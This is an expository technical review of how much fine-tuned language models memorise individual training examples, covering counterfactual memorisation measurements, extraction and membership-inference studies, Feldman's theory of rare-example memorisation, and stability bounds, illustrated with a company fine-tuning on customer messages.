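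*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that share a seed and all settings and differ only in their training examples. The runs differ in whole collections of examples rather than in one, and each example appears several times, on the grounds that a single exposure cannot outweigh what the model has already learned. The manual attributes differences between the resulting models to their data. This is correct in the sense that nothing else varied, but some of the difference may be drift that any other change to the data would also have caused.

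### What measured pairs can prove

Paired runs can prove that a procedure is unstable. If a procedure always places the row at step 200 and stops 50 steps later, the results at step 249 imply that its stability constant for the total loss on such a passage is about 7.5 nats or more. Allowing for sampling error, the constant is very likely at least 6.

No number of pairs of runs can prove that a training procedure is uniformly stable, because the stability constant has to hold for every dataset, changed example and test text. The 24 modified runs in Speck and Shepard covered only three passages, one model size and one position in training. Running more seeds would measure the effect of those passages more precisely, but would not show whether another passage has a much larger effect.

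Suppose the company picks 300 of its messages at random, trains a paired run without each one, and finds that none was memorised. It could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of its messages are memorised, but that could still affect 100 customers. Messages with account numbers may be so rare that the sample includes none. The conclusion would also apply only to this dataset and seed.

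Computing time also limits how many examples can be tested with paired runs. Each GPT-2 run took 9.8 hours, and a separate run for every message would mean fine-tuning the company's model 10,000 times. Researchers who want to measure memorisation across many examples therefore usually retrain on random subsets of the data, so that each run can be used to measure the effect of thousands of examples.

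## How much do fine-tuned language models memorise from single examples?

When each model trains on a random subset of the data, some models see a given example and others don't. The difference between the two groups' average performance on that example estimates its counterfactual memorisation. Regrouping the same models gives estimates for other examples.

Zhang and colleagues used this method in 2021. For each of three datasets of about two million documents, they trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the data. About 100 of the models had therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 had not.

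Comparing one model trained with the example to one trained without it would give a very noisy estimate. Suppose the loss on the customer's account number varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 nats. The difference between the two runs then has a standard deviation of 4.2 nats, which would hide an effect of one or two nats. With 500 runs of each kind, the standard error of the average difference falls to 0.19 nats. Sharing the randomness within a pair reduces the noise only as long as the two runs stay close together. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, 192 models were enough to rank the documents in almost the same order as all 400.

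*TRAP* uses only two models. It splits the data randomly into halves, trains one model on each half, and compares the log-probabilities the two models give to an example. Averaged over random splits and training runs, the difference equals the example's counterfactual memorisation. The estimate for one example is noisy because it comes from a single pair of models, but the average over many examples can still be informative. Each model also serves as the reference for the other, which cancels the advantage of a model that happened to train better.

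Both methods measure an example's effect in datasets smaller than the full one. Models tend to memorise more of each example when they train on less data, so the company would probably overestimate memorisation if it trained models on random halves of its 10,000 messages.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied the method to fine-tuned models that predict which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer. They trained on 25 random subsets and found that high memorisation scores were rare. But they kept or removed all of a user's comparisons together, so each score reflects everything that user contributed rather than a single comparison. Each comparison was missing from only five subsets, so the individual scores are also rough.

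### A measured effect in fine-tuning

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) provide the most suitable data for the company's question in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on questions and answers based on Wikipedia. Of the 1,500 records in the full dataset, 1,000 were unique and the other 500 formed 100 groups of five near-duplicates, whose answers differed by a token or two. They trained 1,000 models, each for three passes over a random half of the records.

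| Average per record | Unique records | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss from including the record | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Overlap between generated and true answer (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence of any record, relative to the second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Including a unique record in the fine-tuning data clearly lowered the loss on it, but the model could not reproduce the answer when given the question. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was also low for questions it had never seen.

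The model reproduced much more of the near-duplicates' answers, although removing any one of these records had only about a third of the effect. When one was left out, about two of its four near-duplicates remained in the training data on average, and the model could learn most of the answer from those. Zhang and colleagues also found that, among news articles with near-duplicates, those with more of them tended to have lower counterfactual memorisation, with a correlation of −0.39.

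The company would therefore need to search its messages for repeated account numbers before it could treat low scores as reassuring.

### From the measurement to a lower bound

For this training recipe, the stability constant for removing a record is at least about 1.41, because a stability constant cannot be smaller than the average effect measured over neighbouring datasets. Meeus and colleagues measured such an average. They in effect tossed a coin for each record in each run, so the models with a given record and the models without it trained on the same mix of other records.

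This argument assumes that each model had its own random order of examples, which the paper does not state. It also assumes that the constant holds across a range of dataset sizes, because the coin tosses made the datasets vary around 750 records. Sampling error should be small, because each average is taken over about 500 models.

If a record is replaced instead of removed, the bound is slightly lower because the new record might also help the model predict the old one. Even the most influential other record typically had only about a ninth of the old record's own effect, so the constant is still at least roughly 1.25.

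The paper does not state whether its loss is an average per token or a total for the record. Common training software reports the average per token. If the loss is an average, a fall of 1.41 nats makes each token about four times more probable on average, and the loss on a 50-token record falls by about 70 nats in total. If the loss is a total, the constant for the loss on a whole record is at least 1.41 nats.

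The true stability constant is probably larger than the average effect, because it has to cover the largest effect across all datasets and texts, including those the researchers did not try. The standard deviation between unique records was 0.29, and the influence of one record on the prediction of a record sometimes reached about 2.

The measurement also tests the theory. Three passes over 750 records in batches of 50 take 45 steps. Their sizes fell from 0.0002 towards zero and add up to about 0.0045. With plain gradient steps and a convex loss, the stability bound would be

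γ ≤ (2L²/750) × 0.0045 = 0.000012L²

L would have to be at least about 340 to allow an effect of 1.41. The average gradient lengths *SoFT* logged during fine-tuning were all below 2. L depends on extreme gradients, so it could be 340, but it is more likely that the theorem's assumptions fail. Meeus and colleagues do not name their optimiser, but if they used Adam, as is usual, the weights could move much further than with plain gradient steps of the same size.

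The company cannot apply the 1.41 figure directly to its own model, because its illustrative run uses a step size 20 times smaller than the initial step size here and about 13 times as many examples. Both differences should reduce memorisation.

### One exposure and several

Each record in that study appeared three times. The closest measurement for a single exposure is still Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 experiment, in which one exposure raised a passage's log-likelihood by 7.5 nats before the effect faded.

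*TRAP* fine-tunes a language model on published medical cases, each labelled with an invented patient identifier. The model learns to give a diagnosis from the case report. The test supplies only the identifier, so the model can answer correctly only if it has memorised which diagnosis belongs to which patient. At the same step size, the model memorised as much from one pass with a separate training step for each case as from 70 passes in batches of 16.

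This is probably because each example in a batch of 16 contributes only a sixteenth of each step. At a fixed step size, the convex stability bound likewise allows 16 times as much change in one pass over single examples as in one pass over batches of 16. Counting passes alone can therefore be misleading, so the company should also consider how far each use of a message moves the weights.

The result was different for student essays, in which only a few tokens were personal details. The model memorised little after a single pass with one step per essay, and more after several passes in ordinary batches.

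With the batch size fixed, more passes generally mean more memorisation. *TRAP* compared models at the point where the loss on held-out examples was lowest with models that had trained for longer. The secrets in this comparison were codes in invented job applications, and the figures are averages over 35 combinations of dataset size and difficulty:

| Memorisation of the secret | Lowest held-out loss | After further training |
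|---|---|---|
| Advantage over the reference model, per token | 0.84 nats | 4.03 nats |
| Secret ranked first among the candidates | 8% | 27% |

Across the experiments, memorisation typically kept rising until training had lasted about ten times as long as it took to reach the lowest held-out loss, then levelled off.

Stopping training early helped less with the personal details in the essays, which the models memorised from the start. A phone number is hard to predict from the rest of an essay. The held-out loss depends mainly on ordinary sentences, and by the time the model predicts those as well as it can, it has already trained on the phone number several times. The same is true of an account number in a customer's message.

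### Step size, dataset size and rarity

Memorisation also rose with the step size in 14 of the 15 series of runs in *TRAP*, but the size of the increase depends on the measure. One measure is how well the probability a model assigns to a secret separates training examples from new ones, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). For the medical cases, this measure rose from about 0.3 at the smallest step size to 0.8 at the largest. It includes a general effect of training with larger steps, which makes a model more confident about everything in its training data.

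Comparing the model with a reference trained at the same step size removes much of the rise. On this measure, the medical cases scored near 0.65 at every step size, and the essays rose from about 0.45 to 0.6. Even at the smallest step size, 0.00001, which the company's illustrative run also used, comparing with a reference showed memorisation in the essays that barely registered in the probability score.

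*TRAP* found that models trained with larger steps had usually memorised more than models trained with smaller steps to the same training loss. In another experiment, a model trained with small steps stayed near chance after 129 passes. After 24 passes, one trained with larger steps made the secrets about 4,400 times more probable than its reference did. That experiment used a single seed, and *TRAP* did not test any explanation for the difference.

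Larger datasets led to less memorisation of each example. For the hardest type of code in the job applications, a score for how well the model's predictions can be told apart from its reference's (0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 with 50 examples to 0.66 with 2,198. The number of passes ranged from 16 to 30 with no consistent trend as the dataset grew, so it does not explain the decline. Training on the other examples seems to undo part of what a model learns from each one, an effect that the convex bound does not account for.

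More data does not have the same benefit for rare examples. *TRAP* mixed 20 applicants' random favourite numbers into a training set of about 2,000 examples, most of which were of an ordinary task that the model could learn. When the model trained on the 20 numbers alone, the held-out loss was lowest after one pass. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept that loss falling for about ten passes, by which time the model had trained on each number about ten times.

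In three runs of the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, training stopped after 4, 19 and 8 passes. The numbers were respectively 99, 2,459 and 8,671 times more probable than under the reference model. These ratios may exaggerate the memorisation, because a reference model that has memorised its own 20 numbers could assign all others probabilities below chance. The ratios also vary so widely that a single run is a poor guide to the average.

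In a related experiment, the effect of mixing did not appear in models with one and eight billion parameters, which learned the ordinary task within one or two passes. Larger models might therefore memorise rare examples less because they need less training. *TRAP* found no consistent effect of model size itself when training stopped at the lowest held-out loss.

### Extraction rates

Studies of extraction cover much larger models, but they measure something different, which is whether a model can reproduce text from its training examples. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned eight models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters, each on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight passes. They then gave the model 12 to 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether it produced the next 20 tokens exactly.

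The average memorisation rate ranged from 12.2% for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to 25.7% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Within the Pythia family, it rose steadily with size. Memorisation increased sharply in the first few passes through the training data, often before the model reached its best held-out loss or test score. Examples usually showed more partial overlap one pass before the model memorised them. Stopping training when the average overlap reached a set threshold reduced the largest model's rate to 11.6%, but also lowered performance somewhat.

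These rates include any text that the models could already complete before fine-tuning. A measurement by Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, shows how large this share can be. They tested T5, an older model with 220 million parameters, before and after fine-tuning, and counted paraphrases as well as exact copies:

| Fine-tuning task | Before | After |
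|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Medical dialogue | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| Classifying film reviews | 0.78% | 0.80% |

More than half of the rate for news summaries was present before fine-tuning. Subtracting this earlier rate gives a rough estimate of what the whole fine-tuning dataset added, but does not isolate the effect of one example.

The task also made a large difference. Zeng and colleagues trained the same model on the same customer reviews, once to summarise them and once to classify them, and the summarising model reproduced more of the reviews. They suggest that models memorise more when the task depends on more details of the input.

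Savine (2024, *AI Safety*) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 3,000 short reports of drug side effects, making three passes over them and updating only small matrices added to the model. A membership inference attack that compared the fine-tuned model with the original scored between 0.68 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

Savine's extraction tests used repeated examples. When one report occurred 16 times in the data, a model reproduced the second half of the report in full when sampled with almost no randomness, but only about a fifth of that half when sampled with more. This result is little evidence of how much a model memorises from a report that occurs once.

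### How one person's data affects another's

How much a model memorises from one example depends on the rest of the dataset. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses into encyclopaedia text, each address once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) for three passes on ten versions of the data, containing from 10% to 100% of the addresses. To extract addresses, they prompted each model with 25,000 random snippets of web text and searched its outputs.

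Random sampling extracted 57 addresses when half of the full set was in the training data and 283 when all of it was. Adding addresses also exposed more of those already in the data. The model trained on the full set revealed more than seven times as many of the first 10% as the model trained on that 10% alone.

This result is consistent with a small stability constant, because the researchers changed many examples at once. But it limits what the company can conclude from testing its current dataset. If the company later adds thousands of messages with similar account numbers, the old numbers may become easier to extract even though the messages containing them have not changed.

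Removing data can have a similar effect. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again, and found new addresses with the same prompts. The prompts produced no more addresses after four rounds. The first model had already given the new addresses relatively high probability, so they were probably close to the threshold for extraction.

Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. As a control, the researchers repeated the original training several times with the same data and settings. These repeats exposed fewer new addresses than either kind of removal, so hardware noise cannot be the whole explanation. Ordinary drift could also push addresses across the threshold, and the control does not rule that out.

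If the company deletes one customer's message on request, it could therefore increase the risk for another customer. A uniform stability bound would also limit this effect, because it covers other people's messages.

### Failed attacks and reassuring averages

If none of 25,000 randomly sampled outputs contains the account number, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of an output containing it is below about 1 in 8,000. This applies only to the kind of prompts the company tested. An attacker who knows the beginning of the customer's message can use a prompt that is much more likely to produce the number.

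An attack that fails can also succeed later, after further training. In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues saved copies of a model throughout fine-tuning and tried to extract addresses from each copy. They found 177 addresses that the model had seen early but that could be extracted only after it had trained on other text. When they removed the later text that contained names from those addresses and repeated that part of the training, only ten of the addresses could still be extracted. Addresses that a model had apparently forgotten also sometimes became extractable again. If the company continues to fine-tune a model after testing it, the company has to test the old messages again along with the new ones.

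Average results understate how much models memorise from a few examples. For 85% of the news articles that Zhang and colleagues examined, including the article in training never raised the share of correctly predicted tokens by more than 20 percentage points, but for a few articles it raised the share by about 65 points. The articles with the largest increases often had unusual formats, such as lists, text in capitals or mixtures of languages. The hardest texts often showed small increases, because the models could not learn them even after many training passes.

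*TRAP* cites an audit of medical imaging models in which membership attacks barely beat chance on average but could identify some patients almost perfectly. It recommends measuring memorisation on the sensitive details themselves and comparing them with similar details the model has never seen. The company could do this for every account number it can find in its messages, but the result would not cover sensitive details it failed to recognise.

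## Does learning rare cases well require memorising them?

The company could make its training procedure more stable so that no single message has much effect on the model, but this may make the model worse at handling unusual messages. Suppose the company fine-tunes a second model to send each incoming message to one of ten departments. Late deliveries come up every day, while thousands of other problems each come up once or twice a year. If the training data contain only one example of a rare problem, the model may have to memorise where that message went to send the next one to the right department.

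### Useful examples and worthless outliers

Feldman turned this idea into a theorem. In his model, data come from many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species against the sky. All members of a subpopulation have the same correct label. The learner may know how widely the subpopulations' frequencies vary, but not how common each one is.

A singleton is the only example from its subpopulation in the training data. If its label can't be predicted from the rest of the data, a learner can get the label right only by memorising it or by luck. Memorising it is worthwhile if the subpopulation is likely to appear again.

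The following numbers illustrate a mixture that Feldman describes. Half of all messages belong to 5,000 problems, each accounting for 1 message in 10,000. The other half belong to 50 million problems, each accounting for 1 message in 100 million. A training set of 10,000 messages then contains about 6,840 singletons. About 1,840 of them come from the more common group, and the problems they represent make up 18% of future messages. The other 5,000 are outliers, and their problems make up only 0.005% of future messages. A learner cannot tell from a single message which group it belongs to, so it has to memorise all 6,840 to get the benefit of the 1,840.

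### The cost of an unfitted example

The main theorem compares a training procedure with the best that any procedure could do with the same amount of data. For singletons it gives

excess error ≥ τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the model labels wrongly)

The coefficient τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in n examples. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, then

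τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once with probability proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The extra α in the numerator of τ₁ is the chance that the next example also comes from that subpopulation. A model that labels a singleton wrongly will get that next example wrong too, so each such mistake adds τ₁ to the expected error. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear two or more times.

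Feldman calculated the increase in error for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation (0.09/n). About 17% of the examples are singletons, so labelling all of them wrongly would add 0.47 × 17%, or 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten equally likely labels, random guessing would get a tenth of them right, so the increase would be about 7 points. The lowest achievable error is about 15%, because 17% of new examples come from subpopulations missing from the training data.

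Ignoring singletons, the training examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation, reduces accuracy substantially only when many subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If every subpopulation either appears dozens of times or is extremely unlikely to come up again, ignoring singletons barely reduces accuracy.

Wrong labels in the data reduce the extra error caused by not memorising singletons, but do not remove it. If a fifth of the labels are random, a singleton's label is still far more likely to be correct than any other label, and at least 80% of the extra error remains. The best procedure therefore memorises some wrong labels too. It need not memorise a wrong label in a common subpopulation, because the learner can infer the right one from the other examples.

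### What a cap on memorisation costs

Under the cap γ that uniform prediction stability sets, training on a singleton can raise the probability of its correct label from p to at most p + γ. The theorem then gives

excess error ≥ τ₁ × (expected number of singletons) × (1 − p − γ)

In the Zipf example with ten labels, p is 0.1. A cap of 0.5 lowers accuracy by at least 3.2 percentage points, and a cap of 0.05 lowers it by at least 6.8. The stricter cap would protect individual examples much better, but it removes nearly all the benefit of learning from singletons.

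Some groups pay more than others. Feldman calculated the cost of a cap of 0.5 for three groups, again with ten labels and Zipf frequencies:

| Group | Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| Large and more varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

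If the large and small groups share one model trained on all 60,000 examples, the same cap reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the small group. Even without a cap, accurate predictions are harder for the small group because more of its subpopulations are missing from the data. Feldman suggests balancing the accuracy losses by using a looser cap for the group that loses more. That group would regain accuracy but give up some privacy, because it would have weaker protection against memorisation.

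### From single points to real data

The basic theorem treats each subpopulation as a single point that can appear repeatedly, but real photographs and messages almost never recur exactly. For such data, one could alter a model so that it gives a wrong answer on every exact training example but is unchanged everywhere else. The altered model would fit none of its training data, yet its error on new data would be practically the same.

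To close this loophole, Feldman assumes that a model's prediction on a training example is tied to its predictions on the rest of the subpopulation. The extra error from each unfitted singleton is then multiplied by the strength of this tie. Feldman proves that the tie is strong for certain linear classifiers when the data have many more dimensions than examples, and argues that neural networks probably behave similarly.

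Experiments with image classifiers support the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples from the training data lowered accuracy noticeably. They also found pairs of similar, unusual images, with one image in the training set and the other in the test set. Removing the training image made the model much worse at recognising the test image.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test that suppressed memorisation while training a model on photographs, with far fewer examples of some classes than others. The model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while the effect on larger classes was mixed. Suppressing memorisation can therefore hurt rare classes most. But the method was probably much less targeted than a cap on how much the model memorises from each example, since a model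 could learn a class from 79 images without depending heavily on any one of them.

Memorising a rare feature may also help with examples unlike any in the training data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves that, for a simplified model, a learner that memorises all its training data can still do well on new combinations of rare features.

### Memorising details that do not matter

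Feldman's theorem concerns labels, such as which department should handle a message, and doesn't imply that the model has to retain the message itself. But in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved that in some tasks an accurate model has to retain almost everything about its singletons, including details that are useless for prediction.

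One of their tasks is a simple version of language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own reference string of d random bits. A training example is the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped at random. Given another beginning produced the same way, the learner has to predict the next bit. The position of that bit isn't known during training, so the learner has to store the whole example, including the flipped bits, which it can't distinguish from the others.

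For one subpopulation with a single example, their bound on the stored information is

I ≥ ((d + 1)/2) × (1 − h(2ε/(1 − δ)²))

Here ε is the error above the best possible, δ/2 is the chance that a bit is flipped, and h(q) is the number of bits of uncertainty in an event with probability q. For strings of 1,000 bits, the average example has about 500. If no bits are flipped, a learner within one percentage point of the best possible error must store at least 430 bits. If a tenth of the bits are flipped, it must store at least 400, including at least 134 that describe the random errors. As the learner approaches the best possible error, the minimum for the random errors rises to 235 bits, which is all the information about them.

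These bounds show that the information is in the model, but not that an attacker can extract it efficiently. Brown and colleagues tested extraction on another task, in which each class fixes a few features and the rest are random. They trained logistic regression and neural networks on artificial data and attacked them using only their outputs. On average, the attacks recovered over 97% of the bits in the singletons.

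More data can reduce the need to memorise. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) studies subpopulations with k examples instead of one. If a subpopulation's members are normally distributed around a centre in d dimensions, an accurate learner must store an amount of irrelevant information at least proportional to d/k. In the task with a few fixed features, the requirement falls much faster, roughly as d/4ᵏ. Additional examples let the learner average out random details and keep only the features that matter most. A rare problem with four examples may therefore require much less memorisation than one with a single example, depending on the structure of the data.

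Whether memorisation is unavoidable also depends on its definition. For convex problems, Attias and colleagues measured how much a model reveals about which examples were in its training data. This can't exceed one bit per example, whereas the measure in the string task counts information about the examples' contents. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) revisits the convex results using random projection and lossy compression, and concludes that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. This does not contradict the results on rare subpopulations, which concern different tasks and a different measure.

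### Does the argument apply to fine-tuning?

What a model already knows before fine-tuning increases p in the formula for the accuracy lost under a cap. Suppose pretraining taught the routing model what the words mean, so that without training on the singletons, it handles nine in ten of them correctly with a probability of at least 0.95 and can only guess at the rest. A cap of 0.05 then need not reduce accuracy on the singletons it already handles well. With the earlier Zipf frequencies, the minimum loss of accuracy falls from 6.8 to about 0.7 percentage points.

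Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to recognise names in text after randomly changing some of the labels. The model soon learned the general patterns, then went several passes through the data before it began to memorise the wrong labels. With 30% of the labels changed, stopping training in this middle phase lowered the score by only 0.9%. A network with the same design but no pretraining had no such phase. This fits Feldman's account if most of the wrong labels belonged to common patterns, which the model could learn from other examples.

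Tänzer and colleagues' results for rare labels fit less well. When they removed most of the sentences containing one type of name, BERT still learned the remaining training examples but did much worse on new ones. On one dataset, it needed about 25 examples to predict the rare label at all and about 100 to do so reasonably well. Memorising those few examples evidently helped little with the rest of their subpopulation, so preventing it would have done little harm. But learning a new label is harder than recognising a rare case of a familiar one, and newer models than BERT may gain more from a single example.

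Some evidence suggests that models can lose much of the text they have memorised word for word without losing their general abilities. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, removed memorised text from Pythia models by altering a small set of influential weights. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a training method by Ghosal and colleagues that stores each memorised sequence in its own set of neurons, so that the sequence is easier to remove without harming general language ability. However, a test of general ability can miss losses on rare cases. The survey also reports that memorisation has its strongest effect in factual question answering, where each fact may be a rare case.

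Unlike a rare fact or problem, the customer's account number does not help the model with anyone else's message. In the string task, the learner has to keep useless bits because it cannot tell them from useful ones, which Brown and colleagues call a crucial ingredient of their argument. They also assume that subpopulations are independent, so data from one gives no information about another. Neither condition holds for customer messages, because a learner could work out from the other 9,999 that account numbers differ between customers and that one customer's number does not help predict another's.

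Memorising the number could still lower the loss if the same customer writes again. If that customer sends 1 in 10,000 of all future messages and always includes the number, perfect recall would reduce the average loss by at most 20.7/10,000, or about 0.002 nats per message. If all 10,000 messages came from different customers who kept writing equally often, recalling every number could reduce it by up to 20.7 nats per message. Memorisation would then be necessary for the lowest possible loss, but only because the loss includes account numbers, which the company does not need the model to predict. The company can replace the digits with a placeholder before training without making the model worse at handling rare problems. This works only for details that the company can recognise as sensitive.

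## Can weaker notions of stability, or restricted fine-tuning, do better?

Theorists can prove smaller stability constants if they average over datasets, examples or test texts instead of covering the worst case of each, but averaging removes the protection the customer needs. The company can instead restrict its fine-tuning to meet the conditions of theorems that give better bounds. One such restriction, training only a final layer with a penalty on large changes, can give a useful guarantee.

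### Averages over datasets and examples

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use a notion called on-average stability. Draw a dataset S and one more example z from the same source, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with its i-th example replaced by z. The procedure has on-average stability ε if

E[ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)] ≤ ε for every position i

where E averages over S, z and the randomness of training. The first model has not trained on z and the second has, so the difference is the counterfactual memorisation of z. On-average stability therefore limits average memorisation, which is all that a bound on the gap between training and test loss requires.

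A bound on the mean effect does not protect any particular customer. A mean of 0.01 nats over 10,000 messages is a total of 100 nats, which could consist of ten effects of 10 nats and 9,990 of zero. An effect of 10 nats makes a text about 22,000 times more probable. If ten of the messages contain account numbers, those could be the ten that the model memorises.

Lei and Ying, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), average the distance between weights instead of the change in loss. One version of their definition uses squared distances:

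E[(1/n) Σᵢ ‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖²] ≤ ε²

This version gives a tighter bound when the training loss is low. According to *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), the expected gap between test and training loss is at most (β/ζ) × (training loss) + ((β + ζ)/2)ε², for any positive ζ. If the training loss is zero, ζ can be arbitrarily small, so the bound becomes βε²/2. With β = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.00005, whereas multiplying ε by a Lipschitz constant of 10 would give 0.01.

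Squaring also gives large effects more weight, so a small average limits them more tightly. If the root-mean-square effect within the company's dataset were 0.01 nats, no single effect could exceed 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 nat. But the definition also averages over datasets, and the effects in the company's dataset could be unusually large.

A guarantee that holds with high probability over new test points has a similar gap. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that fit every training label exactly with the smallest possible weights. It proves that such a network is stable if some of its early layers are stable and the next layer's weight matrix is close to rank one. Here, "stable" means that replacing one training example rarely changes the output much on a new input. A new input will almost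 never be the replaced example, so a network can meet this definition and still memorise that example's label completely.

### Bounds that depend on the data and the starting point

Averaging allowed Kuzborskij and Lampert to prove bounds that vary with the source of the data and with the weights at the start of training. For convex losses and step sizes c/√t, their bound is proportional to

√(c(R(w₁) − R*)) · T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n

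where R(w₁) is the average loss on new data at the starting weights, R* is the lowest achievable average loss, and σ measures how much the gradient varies between examples. Training is therefore more stable if it starts from a model that already does well, as fine-tuning usually does. A uniform bound cannot use this, because it has to cover sources on which the starting model does badly.

Starting from a good pretrained model helps the customer little, though. The model may predict ordinary messages well, but its loss on the account number is still 20.7 nats.

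For non-convex losses, their bound resembles the one by Hardt and colleagues for step sizes c/t. The main change is that a smaller number can replace the worst-case smoothness constant β. This number depends on the average curvature at the starting weights, the starting loss and the variation between gradients. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the change made the bound about ten times smaller for a network with 18,000 weights, and starting from partly trained weights reduced it further.

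The theorem covers only a single pass with very small steps. It requires c to be at most 1/β and at most 1/(4(2β ln T)²). For one pass through the company's messages with β = 100, the second limit is about 0.00000007. The step sizes then add up to about 0.0000007, compared with 0.1 for one pass of the illustrative run. The model would hardly train at all, so with L = 10, the shared starting point alone would keep the change in loss below 0.00015.

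The MNIST experiment does not meet the condition either. Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated β at about 1,692, so c could be at most 0.0006, but they used 0.001. Their comparison shows how the values of the two formulas differ, but neither value is a guarantee for that network.

### A separate bound for each example

*Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (Deng, He and Su, 2021) lets the bound depend on which example is removed and which is tested. A procedure has locally elastic stability βₙ(·,·) if removing zᵢ from any dataset changes the loss on any z by at most βₙ(zᵢ, z). Uniform stability uses the largest value of βₙ for every pair.

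They illustrated the difference with CIFAR10 photographs and a pretrained network, estimating how the loss would change if one image were removed from the final layer's training data. Removing a photograph of a plane changed the estimated loss on other planes about seven times as much as the loss on cats. The largest estimated effect of one removed image on one test image was 3.05, but no image had an average effect above 0.02 across the test images.

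Their bound on the gap between training and test error uses the average effect, so it can be much smaller than one based on uniform stability. But memorisation is the effect of an example on itself, βₙ(z, z), which the average doesn't show. In the approximation they used, the largest effect of an example on itself is at least as large as any effect between two different examples, so the worst case for uniform stability is also the worst case of memorisation.

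The function itself could still provide a certificate for each message, since βₙ(z, z) limits how much the model can memorise z whatever else is in the dataset. For stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss, Deng and colleagues prove that

βₙ(z, z) ≤ ((L + L(z)) L(z)/n) Σ αₜ

where L(z) is the Lipschitz constant for the loss on z alone. In the illustrative run, L is 10 and the step sizes add up to 0.3. A message with L(z) = 1 would have a certificate of 0.0003 nats, compared with the uniform bound of 0.006. For non-convex losses with step sizes 0.01/t, the same message's bound would fall from about 0.05 to 0.011, on a scale from 0 to 1.

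The company could leave out messages with weak certificates, and the other certificates would still hold, though they would be slightly weaker because n is smaller. This is an advantage over testing, since deleting some people's data can make other people's data easier to extract.

But L(z) has to hold for all the weights that training might reach, so measuring the gradient on a few models is not enough. The certificates are also likely to be weakest for the examples that matter most, because the loss on a hard-to-predict account number can have a steep gradient, while the loss on a greeting that the model already predicts well may have a shallow one.

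### Training only the final layer

A language model's final layer multiplies a vector of features by a weight matrix to give each possible next token a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the company trains only this matrix and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, the log-loss is convex. (Some models use the same matrix to read their input, so the company would first have to make a separate copy.)

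Adding a penalty of (μ/2)‖W − W₀‖² to the training loss, where W₀ is the pretrained matrix, makes it strongly convex. We can then use the strongly convex bound with actual constants. If the feature vectors have length at most R, the gradient of one token's loss has length at most √2 R. Suppose the following:

- the training loss is the average over a message's tokens, so its Lipschitz constant is √2 R
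- the account number has three tokens, so the constant for its total loss is 3√2 R
- R is 1 and n is 10,000

Using the first constant for the training steps and the second for the test text gives

γ ≤ 2 × √2 × 3√2/(μn) = 12/(μn)

| Penalty μ | Bound on the change in loss | Largest possible rise in the number's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 nats | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.12 nats | 13% |
| 0.001 | 1.2 nats | 3.3-fold |
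| 0.0001 | 12 nats | 160,000-fold |

The last column assumes that the company trains until it reaches the minimum. The order of the data then doesn't affect the result, so the bound holds in every run, not only on average. With μ = 0.01, one message could raise the number's probability from 1 in a billion to at most 1.13 in a billion.

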